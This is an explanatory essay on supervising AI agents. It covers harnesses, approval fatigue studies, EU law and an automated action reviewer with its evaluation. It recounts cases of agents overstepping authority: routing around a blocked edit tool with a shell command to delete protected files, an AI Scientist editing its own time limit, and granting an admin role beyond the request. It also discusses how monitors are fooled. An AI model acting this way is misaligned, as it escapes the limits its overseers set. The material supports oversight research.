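# Overseeing AI Agents Now, and Whether They Lead to More Autonomous AI

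## What AI agents are and what overseeing them involves

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to act towards a goal a person has given it. For example, an agent can delete a file, while a chatbot without tools can only explain how to do it. Most current agents are built on large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, and people use agents for programming, research and other work done on a computer. *Trustworthy agents*, an April 2026 framework from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes an agent as a model that decides for itself how to proceed and which tools to use. This self-direction makes agents useful, but it is also why people disagree about how to supervise them and what they may become.

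### One task from start to finish

A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) explains that it becomes an agent only when other software gives it memory to carry information from one step to the next and tools to act on something. That software is called the harness. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two popular products for programmers, are harnesses. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) summarizes the relationship as "Agent = Model + Harness".

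Suppose a programmer opens such an agent in a folder that holds two years of work and types "clean up the old files in this project". The harness adds other information to that sentence before sending it to the model. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark paper with an appendix on its harness, lists the additions: instructions for using each tool, facts about the machine, rules of behaviour, and notes kept from earlier sessions. Those notes are the agent's long-term memory. If the programmer mentioned last month that the invoices folder matters, that remark can affect today's work only if the harness saved it and sends it to the model again.

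The model then has to decide what "old" means, because the programmer didn't say. It could mean files nobody has opened for a year, or files that a newer version has replaced. The model picks a reading and writes a plan: list the files with their dates, check which ones the program still uses, delete the others, and run the project's tests. So far, no file has changed. To get the list, the model writes a tool call, which is a request in a format that the harness recognises. This one is to run a command that lists files. The harness finds the request in the model's output, runs the command and returns the result as text. The model reads the list, requests a search for anything that still refers to a script from 2024, reads the result and makes its next request. *SkVM* (2026) describes agents in general by this same cycle of reasoning, tool call and result. The cycle ends when the model writes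 a final answer, such as "Removed 40 unused files; all tests pass", instead of another tool call.

The cycle can run for a long time. An agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, according to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, and every result adds to the text the model must read at the next step. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so at some point the harness condenses the older material, and a warning typed at the start may be lost. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a study of agents in a biology laboratory, lists lost context among the ordinary ways agents fail.

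After an agent finishes, an overseer can review the result and, usually, a trace, which is a record of what the agent read, wrote and did. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats logging every step as a standard function of the harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) considers the loop and context management essential, but lists an auditable record among the parts that some harnesses lack. This disagreement is about a definition, but it matters in practice because nobody can review deletions that weren't recorded.

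### Capability, autonomy and authority

Capability is what the agent can do, which here means finding the files that nothing depends on and removing them without breaking the program. Autonomy is how much of this it does without a person directing or approving the steps. Authority is what people have permitted it to do. If the programmer switches off the approval prompt that appears before each deletion, the agent gains autonomy but no capability. Authority is often defined by settings in the harness. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives as examples the settings for which commands need a person's approval and which folders the agent may write to. Autonomy and authority overlap because a requirement to ask first limits both, but an agent permitted to work in only one folder can still work there unattended all night.

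An agent's capability depends on both the model and its harness, the software around it. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports results for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an agent has to work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments. The model scored 62.7% in the testers' standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning state between requests. A statement about what a model can do therefore often needs to describe the harness too.

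Suppose instead that the agent does its job well. It identifies forty stale files, twelve of them in the invoices folder, which the programmer has placed off limits. The file-editing tool blocks changes to those twelve. The model then deletes them with a shell command, a typed instruction to the operating system, which works because nobody thought to restrict the shell. The files were old, the tests pass, and the final message is identical to the one above. The agent would get full marks on a test of skill, but it exceeded its authority by deleting files from the invoices folder.

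In 2024, Sakana AI introduced the AI Scientist, a system meant to automate research from idea to written paper. Users could set a time limit on each experiment. Passi and Singh recount that when experiments ran over the limit during testing, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have tried to make the experiment faster. Rewriting the limit takes competence, but the system was wrong to try because the limit was the experimenter's to set.

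In the opposite and more familiar failure, an agent deletes a file it has permission to delete because it wrongly thinks the program no longer needs it. Better models should make that rarer, but it is much less clear that they would help with the invoices, since a more capable model may know more ways around a barrier. Some of an agent's authority is also defined only by what the programmer said, or by what any colleague would have taken for granted, and doesn't appear in the settings.

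Passi and Singh trace the difficulty of overseeing agents to what people delegate. Someone who relies on a seatbelt delegates only an action, while someone who gives an agent a goal also delegates the discretion to decide how to reach it. They call the resulting gap between what the person asks for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". How much it matters depends on where the agent runs. Anthropic points out that the same agent has different data access, and different stakes, on a corporate laptop than on a personal phone.

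### Overseeing an agent

Human oversight is people's ability to understand, observe, direct and stop an AI system in time to matter. Some scholars use the word more narrowly. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) discusses a distinction between control, the capacity to start, constrain or end an action, and oversight, which means monitoring others' activities without doing things directly. Passi and Singh treat control as part of oversight. This wider sense seems more useful for agents, because watching an agent delete things offers little protection if one cannot stop it.

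They divide the work of oversight by when it takes place. Steering comes before the agent starts. The programmer can restrict which folders it can use, require approval for deletions, or explain what counts as old. It is hard to know how much to specify, because the agent guesses when it has too little guidance, but writing too much means the programmer has already done most of the job. Biologists and computer scientists argued about this in the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, where they test agents on routine research tasks. In one small experiment there, the agent did slightly worse with a sparse prompt, but the detailed prompt made it produce more text and so cost more to run.

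Monitoring means that, during the run, a person follows the log, answers approval prompts (which people may stop reading once there are enough of them) and halts the agent if something looks wrong. A scrolling log of tool calls is easy to build but hard to use. Passi and Singh want builders to highlight the few signs that would let a person recognise a failure while there is still time to act. Their example is a plot of a walking fly's front legs. The left and right traces should alternate, so a researcher can see at a glance whether the analysis still resembles a walking fly. But the plot can still look plausible when the data are wrong. One common programming language numbers items from zero and another from one, so an agent that carelessly moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The example is also limited as evidence about monitoring, because this team studied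 the results of its agents' runs and did not watch them continuously. It suggests what a good live signal could look like, but doesn't show whether people can keep up with an agent at work.

Auditing happens after the agent has finished, and the laboratory's evidence on it is more direct. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging over all the flies. The agent's figures fell within the accepted range, and the researchers at first believed it had succeeded. When they reviewed its steps, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly's speed happened to be close to the average. They would have missed this if they had checked only the output, just as someone who checked only the final message would miss that the other agent had deleted the invoices.

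Reading the trace can be slow, though. Passi and Singh cite a study in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The answer was two city names, but the agents exchanged 90 messages to reach it, and the log came to 7,230 words. Asking the agent to explain itself is quicker, but Passi and Singh consider this a poor substitute because such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. An audit can also establish what happened but can't undo an irreversible action, such as a deletion with no backup.

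Passi and Singh name four conditions for all this oversight work: knowing what the system can and cannot do, observing what it is doing, controlling how it works, and intervening in time when it fails. They argue that intervention depends on the other three. The programmer with a stop button has no reason to check the invoices if she does not know that the shell can reach them. If the screen shows only a progress bar, she cannot see the deletion coming. If she sees it but cannot restrict the shell, she can only stop the whole job and then decide whether to risk running it again. In the products they examined, builders tended to supply the button and neglect the other three conditions, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. The user may then be blamed for a failure she had little chance of preventing, a position Passi and Singh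 call a "moral crumple zone".

The four conditions are a framework drawn from research interviews and close observation of agents in scientific work. They are useful for identifying what is missing from a particular arrangement, but not for determining how much knowledge or observation is enough, or how often a lack of either causes oversight to fail.

### What would count as general AI

General AI, or AGI, is AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, but people who use the term have very different standards for what qualifies. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same of GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society noted that neither gave a definition or a test. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind,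 thought such announcements were premature.

In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), a podcast interview, Legg defines "minimal AGI" as a system that can do at least the kinds of cognitive task that an ordinary person can. He would test for it in two stages. First, the system attempts a large collection of tasks on which typical human performance is known, and it fails the test if it fails any of them. Then a team with full access to the system's internals has a month or two to look for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system cannot. If the team finds none, the system passes.

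The word "any" makes Legg's two-stage test strict. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, uses "AGI" more loosely, to mean a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. A system that matched people at everything except learning a new job over several months would count as AGI in the report but fail Legg's test.

MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) quotes a different proposal from Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research. He suggested replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, with an "employment test" based on the jobs people do for pay. A system could do many jobs competently and still fail a puzzle that almost anyone can solve. That failure would disqualify it under Legg's rules but might matter little under Nilsson's.

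Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, has suggested a far harder test, the "Einstein Test", which Kanchwala (2026) describes in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. To pass, a system that knew only what people knew in 1911 would have to arrive at general relativity, which almost no human could do. Legg reserves the name "full AGI" for that end of the scale, and defends his lower bar by arguing that a higher one would require machines to do what most people cannot. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a similar formula of Legg's is "a subtle redefinition" of the standard the two men had earlier set out in public. I think both have a point, but they are arguing about which achievement should be called AGI.

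### Three questions that come apart

All of these definitions concern what a system is capable of, which is separate from what it is permitted to do. A system could pass Legg's test without having permission to delete files, while a much weaker agent could hold the passwords to a company's servers. Debates about agents become confused when people conflate three questions. How should people supervise the agents already at work? Does governing those agents prepare anyone for more autonomous ones, or do more autonomous agents pose a different problem? And do present designs, in which a language model calls tools in a loop, lead to general AI?

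Someone who is sure that present designs are a dead end still has to decide whether an agent may have access to the invoices, because the agent could delete them whether or not its design has a future. She may also believe that permissions, traces and the habit of reporting incidents will carry over to whatever design comes next. She would then see overseeing today's agents as useful preparation, even though she doesn't expect their designs to lead to general AI.

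The opposite combination of views is equally coherent. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that AGI may arrive through societies of agents whose joint capacities exceed those of any one model. A reader who agrees has a reason to care how agents are governed, but might well doubt that approving one programmer's deletions teaches much about governing a society of agents. Agreeing that agents could lead to AGI also doesn't settle how different the later problem would be. Genewein and colleagues leave open the possibility that AGI turns out to be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet and slow enough for societies to adapt.

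The answers are related. If general AI will be a language model in a harness, experience with today's harnesses is experience with the same kind of system, which strengthens the case for preparation. But that inference depends on what a person means by general AI. An agent that matches a typical office worker might fit into permissions and review procedures much like those that offices already have. It is harder to say the same of an agent that could produce general relativity, because few reviewers would be able to check its work.

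## The view that people must stay able to supervise agents

Reviewing the work of today's agents is already hard. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people have to judge an agent's actions while it works, and that current products wear down the attention and skill needed to do so. Their position paper relies on other people's studies and reports no experiment of its own.

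The argument starts from the limits of testing. An agent that picks one of ten tool calls at each of twenty steps can follow 10²⁰ different sequences. Real agents have far more choices, because developers build them for tasks that nobody has laid out step by step. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that no one can list every sequence in advance, and add that most organisations cannot afford to test long runs. Reviewing the output afterwards misses some errors and catches others only after they have done irreversible damage. Someone therefore has to assess the agent's actions during the run.

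That conclusion also assumes that only a person can do the assessing. A locked folder stops a deletion in every sequence, including the ones no tester imagined. Mitchell and colleagues accept this and include fixed limits and automated checks among their remedies. They claim that some decisions, such as whether a deletion fits what the programmer meant by "old", call for human judgement, and that the person has to be in a fit state to make them. This is a narrower claim than that a person must approve each step.

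### The irony of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of automation* is about people who supervise automatic systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more a system does, the less its operator practises the work or keeps track of what is going on, so she is least prepared for the rare, difficult cases where she has to take over. They think the same thing happens to people supervising AI agents, who stop reading what they approve, come to accept whatever the system proposes, and eventually lose the skill to spot its mistakes.

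Some people who use agents report that fading attention, which is called approval fatigue. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approved by default. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. Salerno and colleagues also cite a finding that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, but this is weak evidence of fatigue by itself, because most of the requests may have been harmless.

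A survey of 203 developers offers better evidence. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked them how carefully they reviewed an agent's code and how closely they looked at the actions it asked to take. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who are careful with code therefore seem little better protected against a bad action, and code review can't make up for careless approval, because the finished code won't show that the agent read a file of passwords. Both surveys rely on self-reports, but older research on browser warnings and phone permissions found the same decline in attention.

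People relax their oversight unevenly. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which is a sensible use of limited attention. Less reassuringly, Wu and colleagues found that developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than others did, for six of the seven types of action. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were also more likely to approve something without a close look (70% against 43%). That association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more without a close look.

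The next link is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Most research on it concerns older decision aids that recommend actions but don't take them. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to it with a coding agent. In the 36 participants' programming tasks, the agent produced correct code, code with a silent defect that passed the available checks, or code that visibly failed them. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and some misread evidence of it. More attention would not have helped those who misread the evidence. The researchers planted the defects and did not follow anyone for months, so the experiment shows that people miss such errors, but not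 that using agents made them worse at finding them.

Experienced developers take similar shortcuts at work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 of them and found that they rarely watched agents in real time. Many assumed that the agent had followed its plan. Some of this was reasonable, because they had split the work into small pieces they could check at the end. One developer still read and approved every line of serious code. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so these habits may partly reflect one company.

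Most of the evidence for lasting loss of skill comes from people who were not supervising agents. Mitchell and colleagues, for example, cite an observational study of doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies, research on operators of older automated systems, and early results showing weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The evidence about agents is mostly self-reported. A participant in the preliminary interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues said their coding skills were "getting rusty", and the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed found it harder to understand code they had not written, which can happen without any loss of skill. Bainbridge's irony is a good reason to expect deskilling among people who use agents, and researchers should measure whether it happens.

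Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on human approval. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which would make careless approval even easier. They propose this mechanism but do not report observing it in a deployed agent.

### A failure that looked like success

Supervisors need skill because some failures are invisible to anyone who doesn't know how the work should be done. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, an agent used a single fruit fly to represent the whole group in an analysis. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong", because the laboratory's rule is to compute an average for each fly before averaging across flies. Even with a record of the agent's steps, only someone who knew that rule would have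 recognised the mistake.

Another task in the same laboratory shows how specific this knowledge can be. The agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance" (foot on the ground) or "swing" (leg in the air). These labels apply only while the fly is walking, but flies also move their legs when grooming, so the agent had to match its labels against a second file recording when the fly walked. A newcomer might see a tidy graph and have no reason to ask about grooming.

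Passi and Singh conclude, much as Bainbridge did, that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, since people get used to its being right. Their fieldwork makes this plausible but cannot test it, because the scientists were building a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, and were looking for failures. Someone who only wanted to know how fast the flies moved would have had less reason to open the record.

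### What European law expects of overseers

The European Union has written this kind of supervision into law. Article 14 of its AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The high-risk category includes systems that affect access to jobs, education and essential services. An agent that filters job applications would probably qualify, while one that tidies a programmer's files probably would not. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, set out what the overseer must be able to do:

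- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

The article also calls for overseers to stay alert to automation bias, so its drafters knew about at least part of the problem that Mitchell and colleagues describe. These duties do not apply yet, because a 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

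Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the article can work for agents. Its requirements assume that a person can follow the system's actions in real time, but agents act faster than people can read, and several may be responding to one another. An emergency switch that shuts a system down after certain events works only if someone has foreseen those events, which is difficult when the agent is meant to handle new situations. Reversing an action requires a safe state to go back to, which exists for a deleted folder with a backup but not for an email that a customer has already read. Close supervision also costs money and takes away some of the independence that made the agent worth using.

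They also find a gap in how the Act divides duties. The provider must either build oversight measures into the system or tell the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, which ones to adopt. The deployer must appoint competent people with the training and authority to oversee the system, monitor it, and suspend it if serious risks appear. But on their reading, the Act does not clearly oblige the deployer to carry out the provider's measures. A company could buy an agent with a well-designed review screen and not give any of its staff time to use it.

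The objection about irreversible actions is strongest against oversight that happens after the agent has acted. It is also a reason for the agent to ask a person before taking such an action, such as sending an email. But this brings back approval prompts, which lead to approval fatigue unless they are rare enough for people to keep reading them.

### What people do as they gain experience

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people may adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They think the comparison is weak because a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while supervising an agent means keeping track of its plan and authorising the steps. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The company that collected the largest body of data on how experience affects supervision interprets its results more hopefully.

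Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on data from Anthropic's own Claude Code and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the service that lets other companies build on Claude. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. For the sampled tool calls, they could see each call with its surrounding context but could not link calls into sessions. To protect privacy, Claude classified the records and the researchers did not read the underlying data.

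In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rose to over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns (each lasting from when Claude starts working until it stops) among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers have little reason to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

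In the sample of tool calls, about 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% is an upper bound. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications, they found that it was almost always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Human involvement also fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. The irreversible 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 actions, and the percentage doesn't measure how much harm each could do.

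It is less clear whether the rise in interruptions means better supervision, because the figure counts how often people stopped the agent but not how many mistakes it made or how many they missed. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that Claude Code's settings at the time started everyone on manual approval. People who reach 750 sessions may also have always differed from those who gave up after 20. The two trends also don't establish that the people who approve everything automatically are the same people who interrupt.

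The reasons people give for stepping in are more informative. In Anthropic's data, the most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Wu and colleagues found something similar when they asked developers why they intervene. Most named an agent that misunderstood the task (65%) or chose a poor approach (54%), and about half named changes beyond what they had asked for. Only about a third named a risky command or a file the agent should not touch, though such events may be rarer. Still, much of this intervention is ordinary steering towards a good result. It requires someone to notice that the work is going badly, and the agent that deleted the invoices was doing well by that standard.

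Wu and colleagues also found no sign that developers who gave agents more freedom compensated with closer review or more safeguards. Greater autonomy correlated with more approval without close review in 48 of the 77 combinations of activity and action they tested, and with greater use of safeguards in none of 110. The correlations were weak to moderate and came from a volunteer sample. Together with Anthropic's figures, they suggest that experienced users get better at correcting an agent that is visibly off course but check less for errors that leave no visible sign. Neither study measured those errors directly, so this is an inference.

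In August, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that an automated check would review actions in place of the user on most plans. In the company's tests, the check had caught more dangerous commands than manual review. The February figures describe people who had to choose automatic approval, whereas many users now get a version of it by default.

Neither side wants rules that would make people approve every action. Anthropic opposes such rules because they would add friction without necessarily adding safety. Mitchell and colleagues do not want them either, and Article 14 does not impose them. Anthropic would rather ask whether people are in a position to monitor the agent and intervene effectively. The main disagreement is over whether someone who has stopped approving actions stays in that position, and an interruption rate cannot settle it.

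### Remedies and the evidence for them

Mitchell and colleagues propose testing oversight more directly, by planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many the overseer finds. They point to airport security, where software inserts images of weapons into baggage scans to measure how well screeners perform. Overseers who miss errors could be given a break or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that any measurement of oversight could also be used to monitor and punish employees.

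Most of their other remedies are meant to keep people thinking. One is the deliberate pause, which requires some mental work before the agent continues, such as writing down one's own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Experiments with AI systems that advise on decisions found that such pauses can reduce overreliance, although people may like those systems less. The evidence from agents is mixed. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment in which 48 people preferred checkpoints during a task to a single confirmation at the end, but this doesn't show that checkpoints helped them catch more mistakes. They also describe a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority, which suggests that pauses help little if people approve whatever the agent proposes.

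What the person sees during the pause may matter more. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line displays of what has changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files. The diffs may not be the cause, since careful developers may be more likely both to inspect diffs and to refuse risky requests. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display that set out what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Twelve people used it to judge whether the agent's answers were right. They found errors faster than with the older display, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was correct. A study this small could easily have missed a modest benefit, but the extra confidence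 suggests that clearer records may not be enough.

Rotation and rest have a longer history. Mitchell and colleagues suggest enforced breaks, moving people between tasks with and without AI, and splitting long jobs across shifts. They draw on laboratory research on vigilance, a study of boredom among people supervising several drones, and US aviation rules limiting pilots' hours. This evidence makes it likely that a tired overseer does worse, but it doesn't show how long a person can supervise a coding agent before their judgement declines, or whether an hour of other work restores it.

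Protected practice means regularly doing the underlying job without AI, so that someone still knows, for instance, that each fly needs its own average. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers said they worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. So the remedy is feasible, but no one has compared how well these developers and others supervise agents. An employer would also have to accept slower work now to preserve an ability it may need later, and if the agents are good, that need will seldom be obvious.

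Passi and Singh put more emphasis on authority. They want organisations to name who can halt an agent, withdraw its passwords, demand that it run again or dispute a result before anyone relies on it. Those people would need training and paid time, because otherwise the work becomes an informal duty on top of a full job. Mitchell and colleagues add that reviewers should not gain from approving the output, and that employers should drop targets that reward sheer volume. These proposals rest on fieldwork and reasoning about incentives, since neither paper compares workplaces that adopted them with workplaces that did not. They also suit a hospital or a bank better than a programmer working alone, who already has full authority to stop the agent but also wants the job finished.

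## The view that automated checks should replace most approvals

A programmer working alone could let a second AI system handle approvals. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated reviewer, called "auto mode", the default in Claude Code. It allows or blocks the agent's proposed actions, so the user has to decide on very few. Anthropic and Mitchell and colleagues both think people stop reading approval prompts. Anthropic would show fewer prompts, whereas Mitchell and colleagues want to keep overseers attentive.

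### Prompts and plans

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. A prompt usually concerns one command, such as running the tests, while a plan sets out what the agent intends to do. Anthropic infers that people think about plans and often click through prompts by reflex, so asking about each action is a poor use of their attention.

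The two rates don't establish this by themselves. Most commands are harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges, so a careful reader would also approve nearly all of them. A user may also reject a plan only because she prefers another approach. Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. So for many users, the realistic alternative to an automated reviewer was no review.

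Agents also produce too much for people to read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. OpenAI had already added a similar reviewer to Codex in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a safer default for coding agents, which until then had either asked for approval frequently or run with full access.

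If people are to spend their attention on larger decisions, it matters how well they judge them. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a 2026 trial from Anthropic, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with a coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points and only 15% mentioned the agent.

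Both options in that trial were reasonable, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, and the specialists might still have refused a harmful plan. But the result makes it hard to assume that people judge independently whenever a decision is big enough to interest them. A plan also can't show everything that will happen. "Delete the files that nothing uses" looks fine, but the agent may try a shell command that reaches the invoices, and only after the file-editing tool has blocked it.

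### What the reviewer checks

Claude Code first applies any fixed rules set by the user or employer. It then lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder without further review. Most other actions, including shell commands and anything that uses the network, go to the reviewer, a separate language model with a long list of things to block. Anthropic's list includes sending sensitive data outside the organisation, changing a live production system, and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session began.

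The reviewer also has to work out what the user authorised. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to grant a role with full administrative control. The reviewer blocked the action because the role went far beyond the request.

To make these judgements, the reviewer generally receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, explains that withholding these prevents the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision, and keeps hostile text in a file or web page from reaching the reviewer directly. However, the reviewer then lacks some facts. For example, if the agent cancels a computing job by its number, the reviewer may be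 unable to tell whose job it is.

When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and usually tries a safer route or asks the user. The user is also notified and can approve the blocked action for Claude to retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, and the reviewer resumes once the user approves an action. If nobody is available to ask, Claude skips the blocked action and continues with the rest of the job. Users can also require an approval prompt for particular commands, whatever the reviewer would have decided.

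Anthropic quickly grew more confident in this arrangement. Its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, presented auto mode as a safer alternative to skipping all checks, but still recommended running it in an isolated environment. By November, auto mode was the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found that it still missed 7% of a set of synthetic attacks after Anthropic had strengthened it.

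### The experiment with 1,053 testers

The main evidence that the reviewer does better than the user comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Anthropic hired them through a research company to do coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so no dangerous command could run. The reviewer judged the same commands.

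The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and the reviewer blocked 937 (89.0%). The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but if those who reached 50 prompts were also the ones who clicked fastest, part of the decline reflects differences between testers.

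Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that the tester had approved, while testers refused 6 that the reviewer allowed. That means the reviewer and the tester both caught 137 commands (143 − 6) and both missed 110 (1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6).

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
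| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command runs only when both the person and the reviewer allow it, together they stop 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the reviewer alone. Having a person answer every prompt therefore catches six more commands, a gain of 0.6 percentage points. A second check is most useful on the commands the first one misses, but the testers refused only about 5% of those, compared with about 15% of the ones the reviewer caught, perhaps because some commands look less dangerous to people and the reviewer alike.

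This calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with the reviewer in place, but they might read more carefully if they saw three prompts a day instead of a hundred. Even if they caught 17% of what the reviewer missed, the same share of dangerous commands they caught early in a session, they would catch about 20 of the 116, and the combined rate would reach only 91%.

### How far the result reaches

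The programmer Simon Willison, writing the day after the announcement, accepted that the reviewer was better than constant approvals, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. The experiment also did not measure how often the reviewer blocked harmless commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In March, Anthropic had tested an earlier version of the reviewer on 10,000 of its employees' real tool calls, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. That version also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped what the user wanted.

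Anthropic sells Claude Code and commissioned the study, so an independent replication would be valuable. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the setting may have widened it. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command wiped the disk, and they could reasonably have assumed that a test environment was safe. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual and narrowed the gap.

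The paid testers also lacked real users' knowledge of the project, so they had to rely on whether a command looked dangerous in general, which is what the reviewer is built to recognise. The programmer who asked for the clean-up knows that the invoices matter, and she may recognise a mistake in a command that looks harmless to everyone else.

The experiment is good evidence that the reviewer beats a typical person clicking through prompts during ordinary coding, but it can't show that the reviewer beats an engineer checking one change to a production database. In March, Anthropic wrote that switching to the reviewer is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It is hard to know how many people approve actions that carefully. Nearly half the developers in the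 survey by Salerno and colleagues said they read permission requests carefully, but many of the testers who approved a dangerous command might have said the same.

### Harm in real sessions

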